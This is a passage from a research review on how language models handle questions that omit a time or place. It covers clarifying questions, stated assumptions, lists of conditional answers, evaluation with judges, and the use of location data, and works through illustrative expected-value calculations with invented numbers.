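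Only about 31% of conversations contained no wrong assumption and no needless question. A model that immediately gave one valid answer to each question would get almost the same result, because the questions had 3.2 readings on average and the researchers tested every reading. The simulated user could correct every wrong assumption because it had the intended reading. A real person may never discover that an answer was for another country if the answer doesn't name the country.

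None of these studies counted phrases such as "as of 2026" or warnings about the training cutoff, so they don't show how often models date their answers.

### Why a cutoff warning doesn't date an answer

Chatbots sometimes warn that their knowledge may be out of date. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't tell the reader which year the answer is for. Llama 2's outdated answer from an earlier section, that Thomas Tuchel coached Paris Saint-Germain, stopped being true in December 2020, before the model's cutoff in September 2022. The model could have qualified it in several ways:

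| Possible wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "The coach is Thomas Tuchel, but my knowledge may be out of date." | Gives no year |
| "As of September 2022, the coach is Thomas Tuchel." | False, because he had already left |
| "As of mid-2020, the coach is Thomas Tuchel." | None, if the reader wants the coach at that time |

The second wording is worse than the first because it states that the answer was correct in September 2022. Llama 2's answers also reflected many different years, so no single date would be right for all of them.

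A model can't date its answers correctly unless it knows when each fact was true. As the TDBench results showed earlier, models are often worse at giving these dates than at giving the facts themselves.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* includes a related test that identifies a time by an event instead of a year. One prompt begins "At the time of the Higgs boson discovery at CERN, there", and the test measures the tense of the next verb. Four models preferred the past tense throughout, even for future events. This is weak evidence that they fail to place events in time, because "at the time of" usually introduces a past event.

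### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model that doesn't ask for clarification may not recognise that a question has several answers, or it may recognise this and answer anyway. Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie tried to distinguish these two cases in *Knowing but Not Showing*, published in May 2026. They used 1,000 randomly chosen questions from AmbigQA, 575 of which the dataset's annotators had labelled ambiguous and 425 unambiguous. Missing times and missing places are two of the six types of ambiguity the paper describes, which also include shared names.

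They tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two Qwen2.5 models and two Claude models. (The text gives the Claude models as version 3.5, but one table lists version 4.5.) Each model received every question in two separate tests:

- In the answering test, the model had to answer the question. Another model, GPT-5 nano, then recorded whether the response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.
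- In the recognition test, the model had to label the question ambiguous or unambiguous and explain why. The prompt defined ambiguity and mentioned different time periods as a possible cause.

Su and Cardie ran both tests with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question. The table shows results for six of the ten models. The first two columns come from the recognition test without passages, and the last two show how often models asked a clarifying question about an ambiguous question in the answering test:

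| | Ambiguous questions labelled ambiguous | Clear questions labelled ambiguous | Asked, no passages | Asked, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| **GPT-4** | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet** | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| **Claude Haiku** | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

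Nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to look for ambiguity. When answering normally, the ten models asked for clarification on between 0.2% and 4.9% of the same questions. Failure to recognise ambiguity when prompted therefore does not fully explain why they asked so rarely.

However, the word "knowing" in the title overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity. On average, they labelled 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 49% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5 14B hardly distinguished the two groups. Some of these apparent mistakes may be reasonable, because a question that annotators considered clear can still depend on the time or place. Even so, a model that asked for clarification whenever it labelled a question ambiguous would interrupt many users unnecessarily. The models rarely asked, and when they did, they chose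 the wrong questions to ask about too often. Claude Haiku asked slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than ambiguous ones (4.9%).

Retrieved passages made clarifying questions even rarer. The rate fell for eight models and stayed the same for the other two, and the average dropped from 1.2% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. If so, a search for the drinking age that returns a page about one country could make a model less likely to ask where the user lives, even though the page doesn't contain that information.

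The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-5 nano labeled the responses inconsistently. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as refusals. At least 99.2% should therefore have been labeled as answers without a question or refusal, but only 91.7% were. Because the labels disagree by more than seven points, differences of less than one point between models mean little. The study also has no label for a stated assumption, so "21" and "21 in the United States" would be labeled the same way.

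### Making a model ask

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) changed how often a model asks for clarification or declines to answer by altering its internal values, called activations. They used pairs of questions such as "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" and the same question without "2006". Dropping the year makes the question ambiguous because there is also a 1967 film with that title. In other pairs, they replaced a name with an ambiguous one.

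For 64 pairs, they subtracted the average activations for the clear questions from those for the ambiguous ones. They scaled the result to a length of 1 to get what they call an abstention direction, then added it while the model processed new questions:

new activation = old activation + *m* × abstention direction,

where *m* sets the strength of the change. In the small model Qwen3-4B, adding the direction at some middle layers made the model ask or decline more often when a question was ambiguous. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, and random directions had no clear effect.

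For example, one question was about when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, but it didn't identify the bill. The unaltered model confidently answered 1940. After the change, it replied "Please specify which bill you are referring to".

So a model that normally guesses can ask for a missing detail without retraining. But the intervention also made the model decline to answer more of the clear questions, and the activations for clear and ambiguous questions were not well separated in the middle layers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the intervention increases asking than that the model had already detected that the year was missing. It covered only two small models and did not test whether they could state an assumption while answering.

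### When judges receive a context

Developers often compare models by having people or other models choose the better of two answers. If the question doesn't state a context, the judge has to assume one too. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested how judgments change when the judge receives a context.

They started with 3,580 queries from five collections used to test models and kept 1,881 that three models agreed needed more context. They created a context for each query by generating follow-up questions and choosing one answer to each. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context could include the user's high blood pressure. The contexts averaged about nine details, which could include the user's location, age, expertise or preferred answer length.

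The team compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the judges received the context. In the second, only the judges received it, so they compared the same kind of default responses as before. In the third, the models received it too and could adapt their responses. The table shows the first model's lead over the second in percentage points, so a change of sign means that the preferred model changed:

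| | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o over Gemini 1.5 Flash** | Models | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| | People | −9 | −10 | +20 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet over Llama 3.1 405B** | Models | 0 | −10 | +51 |
| | People | +21 | +9 | +31 |
| **Gemma 2 27B over Jamba 1.5 Large** | Models | +16 | −6 | +28 |
| | People | −15 | −13 | +15 |

Giving the context only to the judges changed the model judges' preference in all three pairs, although Claude had led Llama by only 0.3 points. It didn't change the human judges' preference in any pair. The human judges preferred a different model in two pairs when the models also had the context, but the responses had changed too.

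The study is stronger evidence about model judges than about people. The human results come from at most 100 queries per condition, so each lead could be off by about 20 points. When only the judges received the context, agreement among human judges rose by 3 to 5 points, which was not statistically significant, while agreement among model judges rose by 8 to 11 points.

Malaviya and colleagues also examined which users default responses suit best. GPT-4o answered queries without any context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant each response was to different kinds of user. Gemini rated the responses as more relevant to users from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults.

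This finding is tentative. Gemini supplied the ratings and could itself treat Western circumstances as normal, so the team also asked people to rate responses to 25 queries for each of three attributes. Their ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for culture (0.53) but weakly for income (0.28), so the evidence for a Western default is better than the evidence for a wealthy one. The team says the conclusion needs stronger agreement between people and models.

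### What a judge can miss

An answer that doesn't name the country it assumes looks correct and complete to a judge who assumes the same country. An American judge may not notice that "The legal drinking age is 21" leaves out the country. A judge in Japan may mark the same answer as a factual error, although adding "in the United States" would make it true.

The two judges would disagree even if both checked their facts carefully. A majority verdict can hide the problem if most judges live in one country. Judges in many countries may record more errors, but the total will combine false statements with true ones that lack a qualifier. Correcting a false statement requires a different fact, whereas the American answer needs only the name of the country. Zhang and Choi's method of scoring each answer against every recorded context, described earlier, would help separate the two.

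Time creates the same problem. A judge using an old answer key may accept an outdated answer that a judge checking today's news would reject, and nothing in either verdict shows that the missing date is the cause.

A simple calculation shows how judges could unintentionally reward silence. Suppose that a share *s* of judges have the same default as the model. They give the silent answer full marks but take off a small amount *c* for the extra words in a stated assumption. The other judges give the silent answer nothing and the stated one a partial mark *v*, because it is true but not for their country. The silent answer then gets the higher average mark when

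*s* × *c* > (1 − *s*) × *v*.

With the invented values *c* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.5, an answer that doesn't state its assumed time or place does better than one that does when 95% of judges share the model's default (0.0475 against 0.025), but worse when 80% do (0.04 against 0.1). Even a slight preference for short answers can therefore favour leaving the assumption unstated if nearly all the judges share the same default.

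### Do training rewards keep models silent?

Su and Cardie propose that models don't mention ambiguity because training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, and mentioning it often earns less reward. This is a conjecture, because they measured how trained models behave but didn't examine the models' rewards or train models with different rewards.

Sadi and colleagues discuss a related theory that tests which count only correct answers teach models to guess. Their results are consistent with it, since the models usually guessed and seldom said so, but they explicitly make no claim about the mechanism. Their own scoring initially had a similar problem, because it marked many replies that only asked for the missing information as wrong. Where both raters had scored the same reply of this kind, they had made the same mistake. A later check reclassified 247 replies as requests for clarification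 or refusals. A developer who used the original scores for training would have penalised many models for asking.

Instructions to be brief may also discourage models from listing answers for several places. In the jurisdiction audit, asking for a direct and concise answer cut the share of English responses that compared several countries from about 46% to 28%. These comparisons were mostly replaced by general responses that named no country, rather than by responses about a single country.

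Training may not always teach models to leave the assumed place unstated. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models listed answers for more countries than their base versions did. Further training can therefore make a model less likely to rely on a single country, even if it doesn't make the model ask which country the user means.

Some of the failure to state a time or place may come from the original training text rather than from rewards. People usually leave out a time and place that their readers share, so a model trained to continue their text would learn to do the same. Comparing how often base and tuned versions of the same model name the country or year would help separate the two explanations.

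## When should a system assume, state its assumption, list answers or ask?

A silent assumption can mislead the user, while a question gives them extra work. Which is worse depends on how often the default context is right and how much harm a wrong answer does. No study seems to have measured both of these for a real chatbot, but a calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-off.

### Comparing the options

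Suppose a user asks for the legal drinking age, and the model's default country is right with probability *p*. All the values here are invented:

- A right answer is worth 1.
- A wrong answer with a silent assumption costs 3, because the user may act on it.
- A wrong answer with a stated assumption costs 0.3, because the user can see that it is for another country and loses only some time.
- Stating the assumption costs 0.02 for the extra words.
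- Asking costs 0.3 for the extra exchange, after which the model gives the right answer.

The expected values are then

silent = *p* − 3(1 − *p*),

stated = *p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) − 0.02,

asking = 1 − 0.3.

Evaluating a list requires one more invented number, a reading-time penalty of 0.05 for each additional answer. The list in the table covers three countries, which account for 70%, 15% and 5% of the people asking in the first column and 95%, 2% and 1% in the second.

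| | Default right 70% of the time | Default right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent assumption** | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| **Stated assumption** | 0.59 | 0.915 |
| **List for three countries** | 0.75 | 0.854 |
| **Asking** | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the default assumption is right 70% of the time, an answer that doesn't state it is worse than no answer, which has a value of 0. Adding "in the United States" to the same answer raises its value by 0.79.

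Silence beats a stated assumption only when the expected harm from leaving it out is smaller than the cost of the extra words:

(3 − 0.3)(1 − *p*) < 0.02, or *p* > 99.3%.

A stated assumption beats a question when

1.3(1 − *p*) + 0.02 < 0.3, or *p* > 78.5%.

The 1.3 is the difference between a right answer and a wrong one with its assumption stated. Another country is worth adding to a list if its share of the people asking, multiplied by 1.3, exceeds 0.05, which means a share above 3.8%. The third country in the first column passes this test, but the second country in the other column doesn't.

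### Which numbers are unknown

The most important unknown is *p*, how often the assumed country is right for the people who ask. LocQA and the jurisdiction audit measured which country models assume, but not *p*. Even if a company estimated *p* from its user records, the average could mislead, because people who ask about visas or foreign tax rules are more likely than other users to live outside their language's main country.

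The harm done by an error also varies between questions. If a silent mistake about the first day of the week carries a penalty of 0.4 instead of 3, leaving the assumption unstated is better than stating it once the default is right 80% of the time. If a wrong emergency number carries a penalty of 30, the default has to be right more than 99.9% of the time. Mistakes on legal questions can be serious too. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* cites a guide to British employment disputes which warns that chatbots apply foreign law and miss tribunal deadlines.

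A stated assumption helps only readers who notice it. If half of readers overlook "in the United States" and act on the wrong answer, the average penalty for a wrong stated assumption rises from 0.3 to 1.65. Stating the assumption is then better than asking only if the default is right at least 89% of the time, up from 78.5%.

The calculation is also unfair to stated assumptions in one way. It treats a user who receives the American age as leaving without the right one, but in a chat that user can reply "I'm in Japan". If the reply costs 0.3, the same as answering a question, the value of a stated assumption becomes

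1 − 0.02 − 0.3(1 − *p*),

which is 0.89 when the default is right 70% of the time and 0.965 when it is right 95% of the time. Asking first makes every user reply, while stating an assumption makes only the users with a different country reply. On these numbers, stating beats asking unless the default is right less than about 7% of the time.

Asking first is still better when a correction would come too late, such as when a system is about to file a form. It also makes sense before a long task whose result would be useless if the system assumed the wrong country.

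### Missing time needs a different remedy

The asking row holds only if the user's reply lets the model answer correctly. This is often true for place, because people normally know which country they mean. Asking "Which year do you mean?" is less useful, since someone who asks "Who is the president?" almost always means now. The model may still lack the current fact, which the user can't supply.

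A system should search when an answer may have changed. If it can't search, it can give the date of its latest evidence for the answer, though models often don't have that date. Asking the user about time is useful mainly when the period is unclear, as in "Who was president during the crisis?"

### Attaching a condition to each answer

A list is useful only if readers can tell which answer applies to them. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can pair each answer with the condition under which it is correct. For the drinking age, the conditions might be "in the United States" and "in Japan". The paper's example is "When did the US leave the gold standard?" The answer can be 1933, when the government suspended the conversion of dollars into gold within the country; 1968, when it dropped the legal requirement for gold reserves; or 1971, when it ended international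 conversion.

The dataset has 2,000 questions drawn from AmbigQA's Google queries. GPT-4o first removed questions whose different readings didn't lead to meaningfully different answers. A search program then found Wikipedia passages for each remaining question, and GPT-4o used them to draft conditions, answers and citations. Six annotators checked the drafts and sent faulty ones back for revision. GPT-4o's first drafts were satisfactory for 40% of the questions, and two more rounds raised this to 85%. Model fees were about $1,000, and the work took 150 hours, or four and a half minutes per question.

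A stated condition can be wrong. In an early version of the study, Li and colleagues used the question "Who was the king of England in 1688?" Their conditions make James II king until December 1688 and William III from then on. But William and Mary accepted the crown in February 1689 by the modern calendar, which was still 1688 in the English calendar of the time because its year began in March. A reader who trusted the stated dates would name the wrong king for a period of several weeks.

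The study used three main scores, each from 0 to 1:

- **Condition score:** how well the model's conditions match the reference conditions, as graded by another language model.
- **Answer score:** how well its answers match the reference answers, graded in the same way.
- **Citation score:** the share of the passages cited by the model that the reference also cites.

All the models received the retrieved passages. They answered directly, wrote their own conditions before answering, or received the reference conditions. Their answer scores were:

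| | No conditions | Own conditions | Reference conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| **GLM4-plus** | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| **Average of all eight models** | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The average gains in the study's abstract, 11.75% and a further 7.15%, are points on the 0-to-1 scale multiplied by 100. In relative terms, the average score rose by about 60% when conditions were written first.

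GPT-4o's lead is hard to interpret because GPT-4o also drafted the reference conditions and answers. Its own conditions may have worked almost as well as the reference ones because it drafted both. The reference conditions can also reveal part of the answer, since a condition that mentions the events of 1971 makes the date easy to find. A model asked to write conditions may also list more answers than one that replies directly, so some of the gain may come from the extra answers rather than the conditions.

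Li and colleagues report that the method also raised GPT-4o's score on another dataset, ALCE-ASQA, from 0.374 to 0.471. But their 2,000 questions came from that dataset, so this is weak evidence that the method would work on different kinds of question.

GPT-4o gave slightly fewer answers than the reference, while GLM4-plus and three of the small models gave about one too many. The published scores don't separate questions that lack a time or place from other ambiguous questions. The method suits questions that lack a place, because "in Japan" is a short and clear condition, but it can find only the countries that appear in the retrieved passages.

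Some answers need a condition even when there is no alternative answer to list. In the *ConditionalQA* dataset (2021), 803 questions have answers that hold only under certain conditions, and 390 of these have just one answer. Similarly, the earlier question about using maternity capital to build a house may have no answer for any other country, but adding "in Russia" still lets the reader judge whether the answer applies.

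### Training a model to list interpretations

A developer can train a model, rather than prompt it, to list several answers when a question is ambiguous and give one when it is clear. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Each response gives up to five interpretations, with an answer for each.

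The reward compares the model's answers with the reference answers. A program pairs them one to one in the way that gives the highest total similarity. The reward is then

for ambiguous questions: total similarity ÷ number of reference answers,

for clear questions: total similarity ÷ number of answers the model gave.

The first formula rewards finding all the correct answers (recall), and the second rewards not adding incorrect ones (precision). Suppose a model gives three answers to an ambiguous question with two reference answers, and two of the three are right. It gets the full reward of 1, because the extra answer doesn't lower recall. If it gives three answers to a clear question and one is right, it gets only about a third.

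This method needs several correct answers for each training question, but nobody has to write the interpretations. Saparina and Lapata trained a model with four billion parameters, Qwen3 4B, and used three ambiguous questions for every clear one. They tested it on two kinds of task, questions about a passage of text (the Abg-CoQA dataset) and requests for information from a database (Ambrosia). The table shows how often the model found every reference answer to an ambiguous question and what percentage of its answers to clear questions were correct:

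| | Passages: found all answers | Passages: precision, clear | Databases: found all answers | Databases: precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt only, 4B** | 45.5 | 40.6 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| **Prompt only, 235B** | 45.5 | 42.1 | 18.3 | 57.8 |
| **Fine-tuning on examples, 4B** | 20.3 | 70.6 | 58.8 | 74.7 |
| **Reinforcement learning, 4B** | 61.0 | 40.7 | 74.1 | 74.7 |

A model trained with reinforcement learning found more complete sets of answers than a prompted model did, even one almost 60 times as large. On a third dataset, which was not used in training, it found every answer for 49% of database requests, compared with 9% for a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

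The trained model's weakness is in clear questions about passages. Nearly 60% of its answers to them were wrong or unnecessary, the same as before training, even though the reward for clear questions was meant to prevent this. This may be because a large share of the training questions were ambiguous, and extra answers to those carried no penalty. A chatbot with this habit would often list alternatives in response to clear questions.

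Three people judged 172 pairs of interpretations and answers, and found that the interpretation explained the answer in about nine out of ten. This is useful even when the answer is wrong, because a user can quickly reject an answer labelled with an interpretation they didn't intend.

Saparina and Lapata also compared their model with ACT, a method that trains a model to ask clarifying questions. On the passage questions, their model's listed answers were more similar to the reference answers than ACT's were (83.0 against 75.1). But the two methods used different base models, and the score doesn't measure the effort of reading a list or replying to a question, so the result doesn't show which method users would prefer.

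The study tested ambiguity about time only within a text. One passage describes several states that ruled Silesia, and the question "What other state ruled it?" doesn't say in which century. The answer depends on which period in the passage the question means, not on when someone asks it. The limit of five interpretations is also a problem for questions about place. A question about emergency numbers has a separate answer for each of nearly 200 countries. Saparina and Lapata suggest that a clarifying question may be better when there are more than five interpretations. A shorter list has to leave countries out, and LocQA's results suggest that the American answer would often stay on it.

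### When a model knows only one answer

Listing answers and asking a question both require a model that can produce more than one answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) separates the answers that a question allows from those that a particular model can produce. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned only about the later film will answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time, so a method that detects ambiguity by comparing the model's answers will miss it.

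If *W* is the set of correct answers and *M* is the subset that the model can produce, their rule is:

| Answers in *M* | Response |
|---|---|
| **None** | Decline to answer |
| **One** | Answer |
| **Two or more** | Ask which is meant |

By this rule, a model with more knowledge has more reason to ask. In the tests, larger models could produce more of the correct answers, but even the largest fell well short of the full set.

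To estimate *M*, Tang and colleagues developed a method called CircleClar. For the emergency number, it would work as follows:

1. The model lists all plausible answers several times, and a program combines the lists. Suppose they contain 911, 112 and 555.
2. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits. For 911, it might write "What is the emergency number in the United States?"
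3. The model answers each rewritten question several times.
4. The program keeps an answer if the model returns to it often enough. If the model can't write a question that reliably leads back to 555, the program drops it.

The method treats two rewritten questions as equivalent if they have the same answer. "In the United States" and "in Indonesia" would count as one interpretation of the drinking-age question, since the age is 21 in both. This matches Zhang and Choi's definition, under which a change of place matters only if it changes the answer. But if a system kept only the American version, an Indonesian reader would not learn from it that the age is also 21 in Indonesia.

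The researchers tested the method on 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, 100 questions that they had checked more carefully, and 96 database requests. On the 100 checked questions, they compared the answers each method found with those that the model could reliably give when the question was clear. The F1 scores for two of the four models were:

| | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Listing the answers once** | 59.4 | 68.5 |
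| **ICE, an earlier method adapted for this test** | 63.9 | 77.9 |
| **CircleClar** | 74.1 | 68.9 |

CircleClar was the best method in seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but for GPT-5.5 it was hardly better than asking once for a list. The check in steps 2 to 4 mainly removes false answers, and larger models produce fewer of those.

CircleClar also did best in most tests of whether to answer, ask or decline. However, Tang and colleagues defined the correct choice by their own rule, so these tests don't show that the rule serves users well. The rule seems risky when a question leaves out the place. A model that has learned only the American emergency number would answer "911", silently assuming that the user is in America.

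The invented values from the start of this section suggest that a model that knows only its default country's answer should state its assumption rather than ask. Suppose that, after asking, it declines to answer for any other country, which is worth 0. Asking is then worth *p* − 0.3, or 0.4 when the default is right 70% of the time. Answering with the assumption stated is still worth 0.59, and answering without stating it is still worth −0.2. Learning the user's country doesn't give the model a fact it lacks, but the words "in the United States" can still stop a user elsewhere from relying on 911.

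A model may also have learned that emergency numbers differ between countries without having learned the other numbers. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out interpretations that a model can identify but can't answer. Such a model could still add the country's name to its answer, even though *M* contains only one answer.

The check can also miss outdated facts. If a model always names a football club's former coach as the current one, it will give the same name when asked the rewritten question, and the answer will pass. The researchers note that consistent errors can survive this way. They don't report separate results for questions that lack a time or place.

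### What developers prescribe

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has changed its advice on unclear requests. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* shows that the first edition listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. By 2025, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rule was "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." Under the newer wording, a model can state its assumption instead of making it silently or asking a question. The rule is a guideline, the lowest level in the document, so users and developers can override it.

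Under the Spec, an assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask before acting where appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). Its example of a misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Asking first fits the calculation above, because the user can't easily undo a deletion. The rule doesn't specify how likely or how serious an error has to be before asking is appropriate.

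Anthropic has tended to advise answering first in ordinary conversation. The system prompts it published for its Claude models in 2025 included an instruction to try to address an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question at a time. A model asked for the legal drinking age could follow this by giving the American age, naming the country and then asking where the user lives. But the instruction doesn't require the model to state its assumption, so answering only "21" would also comply.

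Developers also want short, direct answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary caveats. An American asking about the drinking age may find "in the United States" unnecessary, but a Japanese user needs it. The notes don't say whether the update affected such phrases.

The rules are still changing. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec, which is relevant to answers that may be out of date. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another revision, dated 29 October 2026, with guidance on human intent, memory and personalization. Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that systems will follow it, as the low rates of clarifying questions in the previous section show.

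### Using location data

An operator can often avoid both guessing and asking by giving the model the user's location. In the invented example, if location data raised the chance of assuming the right country from 70% to 95%, the value of an answer with a stated assumption would rise from 0.59 to 0.915. The answer should still name the country, because 95% is below the 99.3% at which leaving the assumption unstated becomes the best choice.

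The main difficulty is that a person's location isn't always the place the question is about. Different kinds of data also reveal different things:

| Question | Place that matters | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **What is the emergency number?** | Where the user is now | Device location or internet address |
| **When is my tax return due?** | Usually where the user is resident for tax | Country in the user's account |
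| **Can I vote by post?** | Where the user has the right to vote | Often only the user's own statement |
| **Which plug adapter do I need?** | Where the user is going | Earlier messages about a trip |

If a German resident on holiday in Thailand asks for the emergency number, the device's location leads to the right answer, but a question about their tax deadline needs the country in their account. A system that relied on only one of these would confidently give some wrong answers whenever people travel or move. An internet address can also be misleading, because a virtual private network can make a user in one country appear to be in another.

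The best argument for using location despite these problems is safety. Someone who needs an ambulance shouldn't have to answer a question first, and a traveller may not know the local number. Privacy is the best argument against it. A journalist or someone hiding from a violent partner may have good reason to conceal their location, and a chatbot that mentions their city could reveal it to anyone who later reads the conversation. The model could also disclose the location to other companies by including it in search queries.

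Most of these questions don't need a precise location. The country is enough for the currency or the emergency number, and a state or province is enough for many legal questions. An operator's software could work out the country from the user's IP address, which the service already receives with every request, and pass only the country's name to the model. It could ask permission before using anything more precise, and let users set a home country that differs from their current one.

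Location data can't supply missing facts either. In the earlier study of American voting questions, models gave incomplete answers even when they had the right state.
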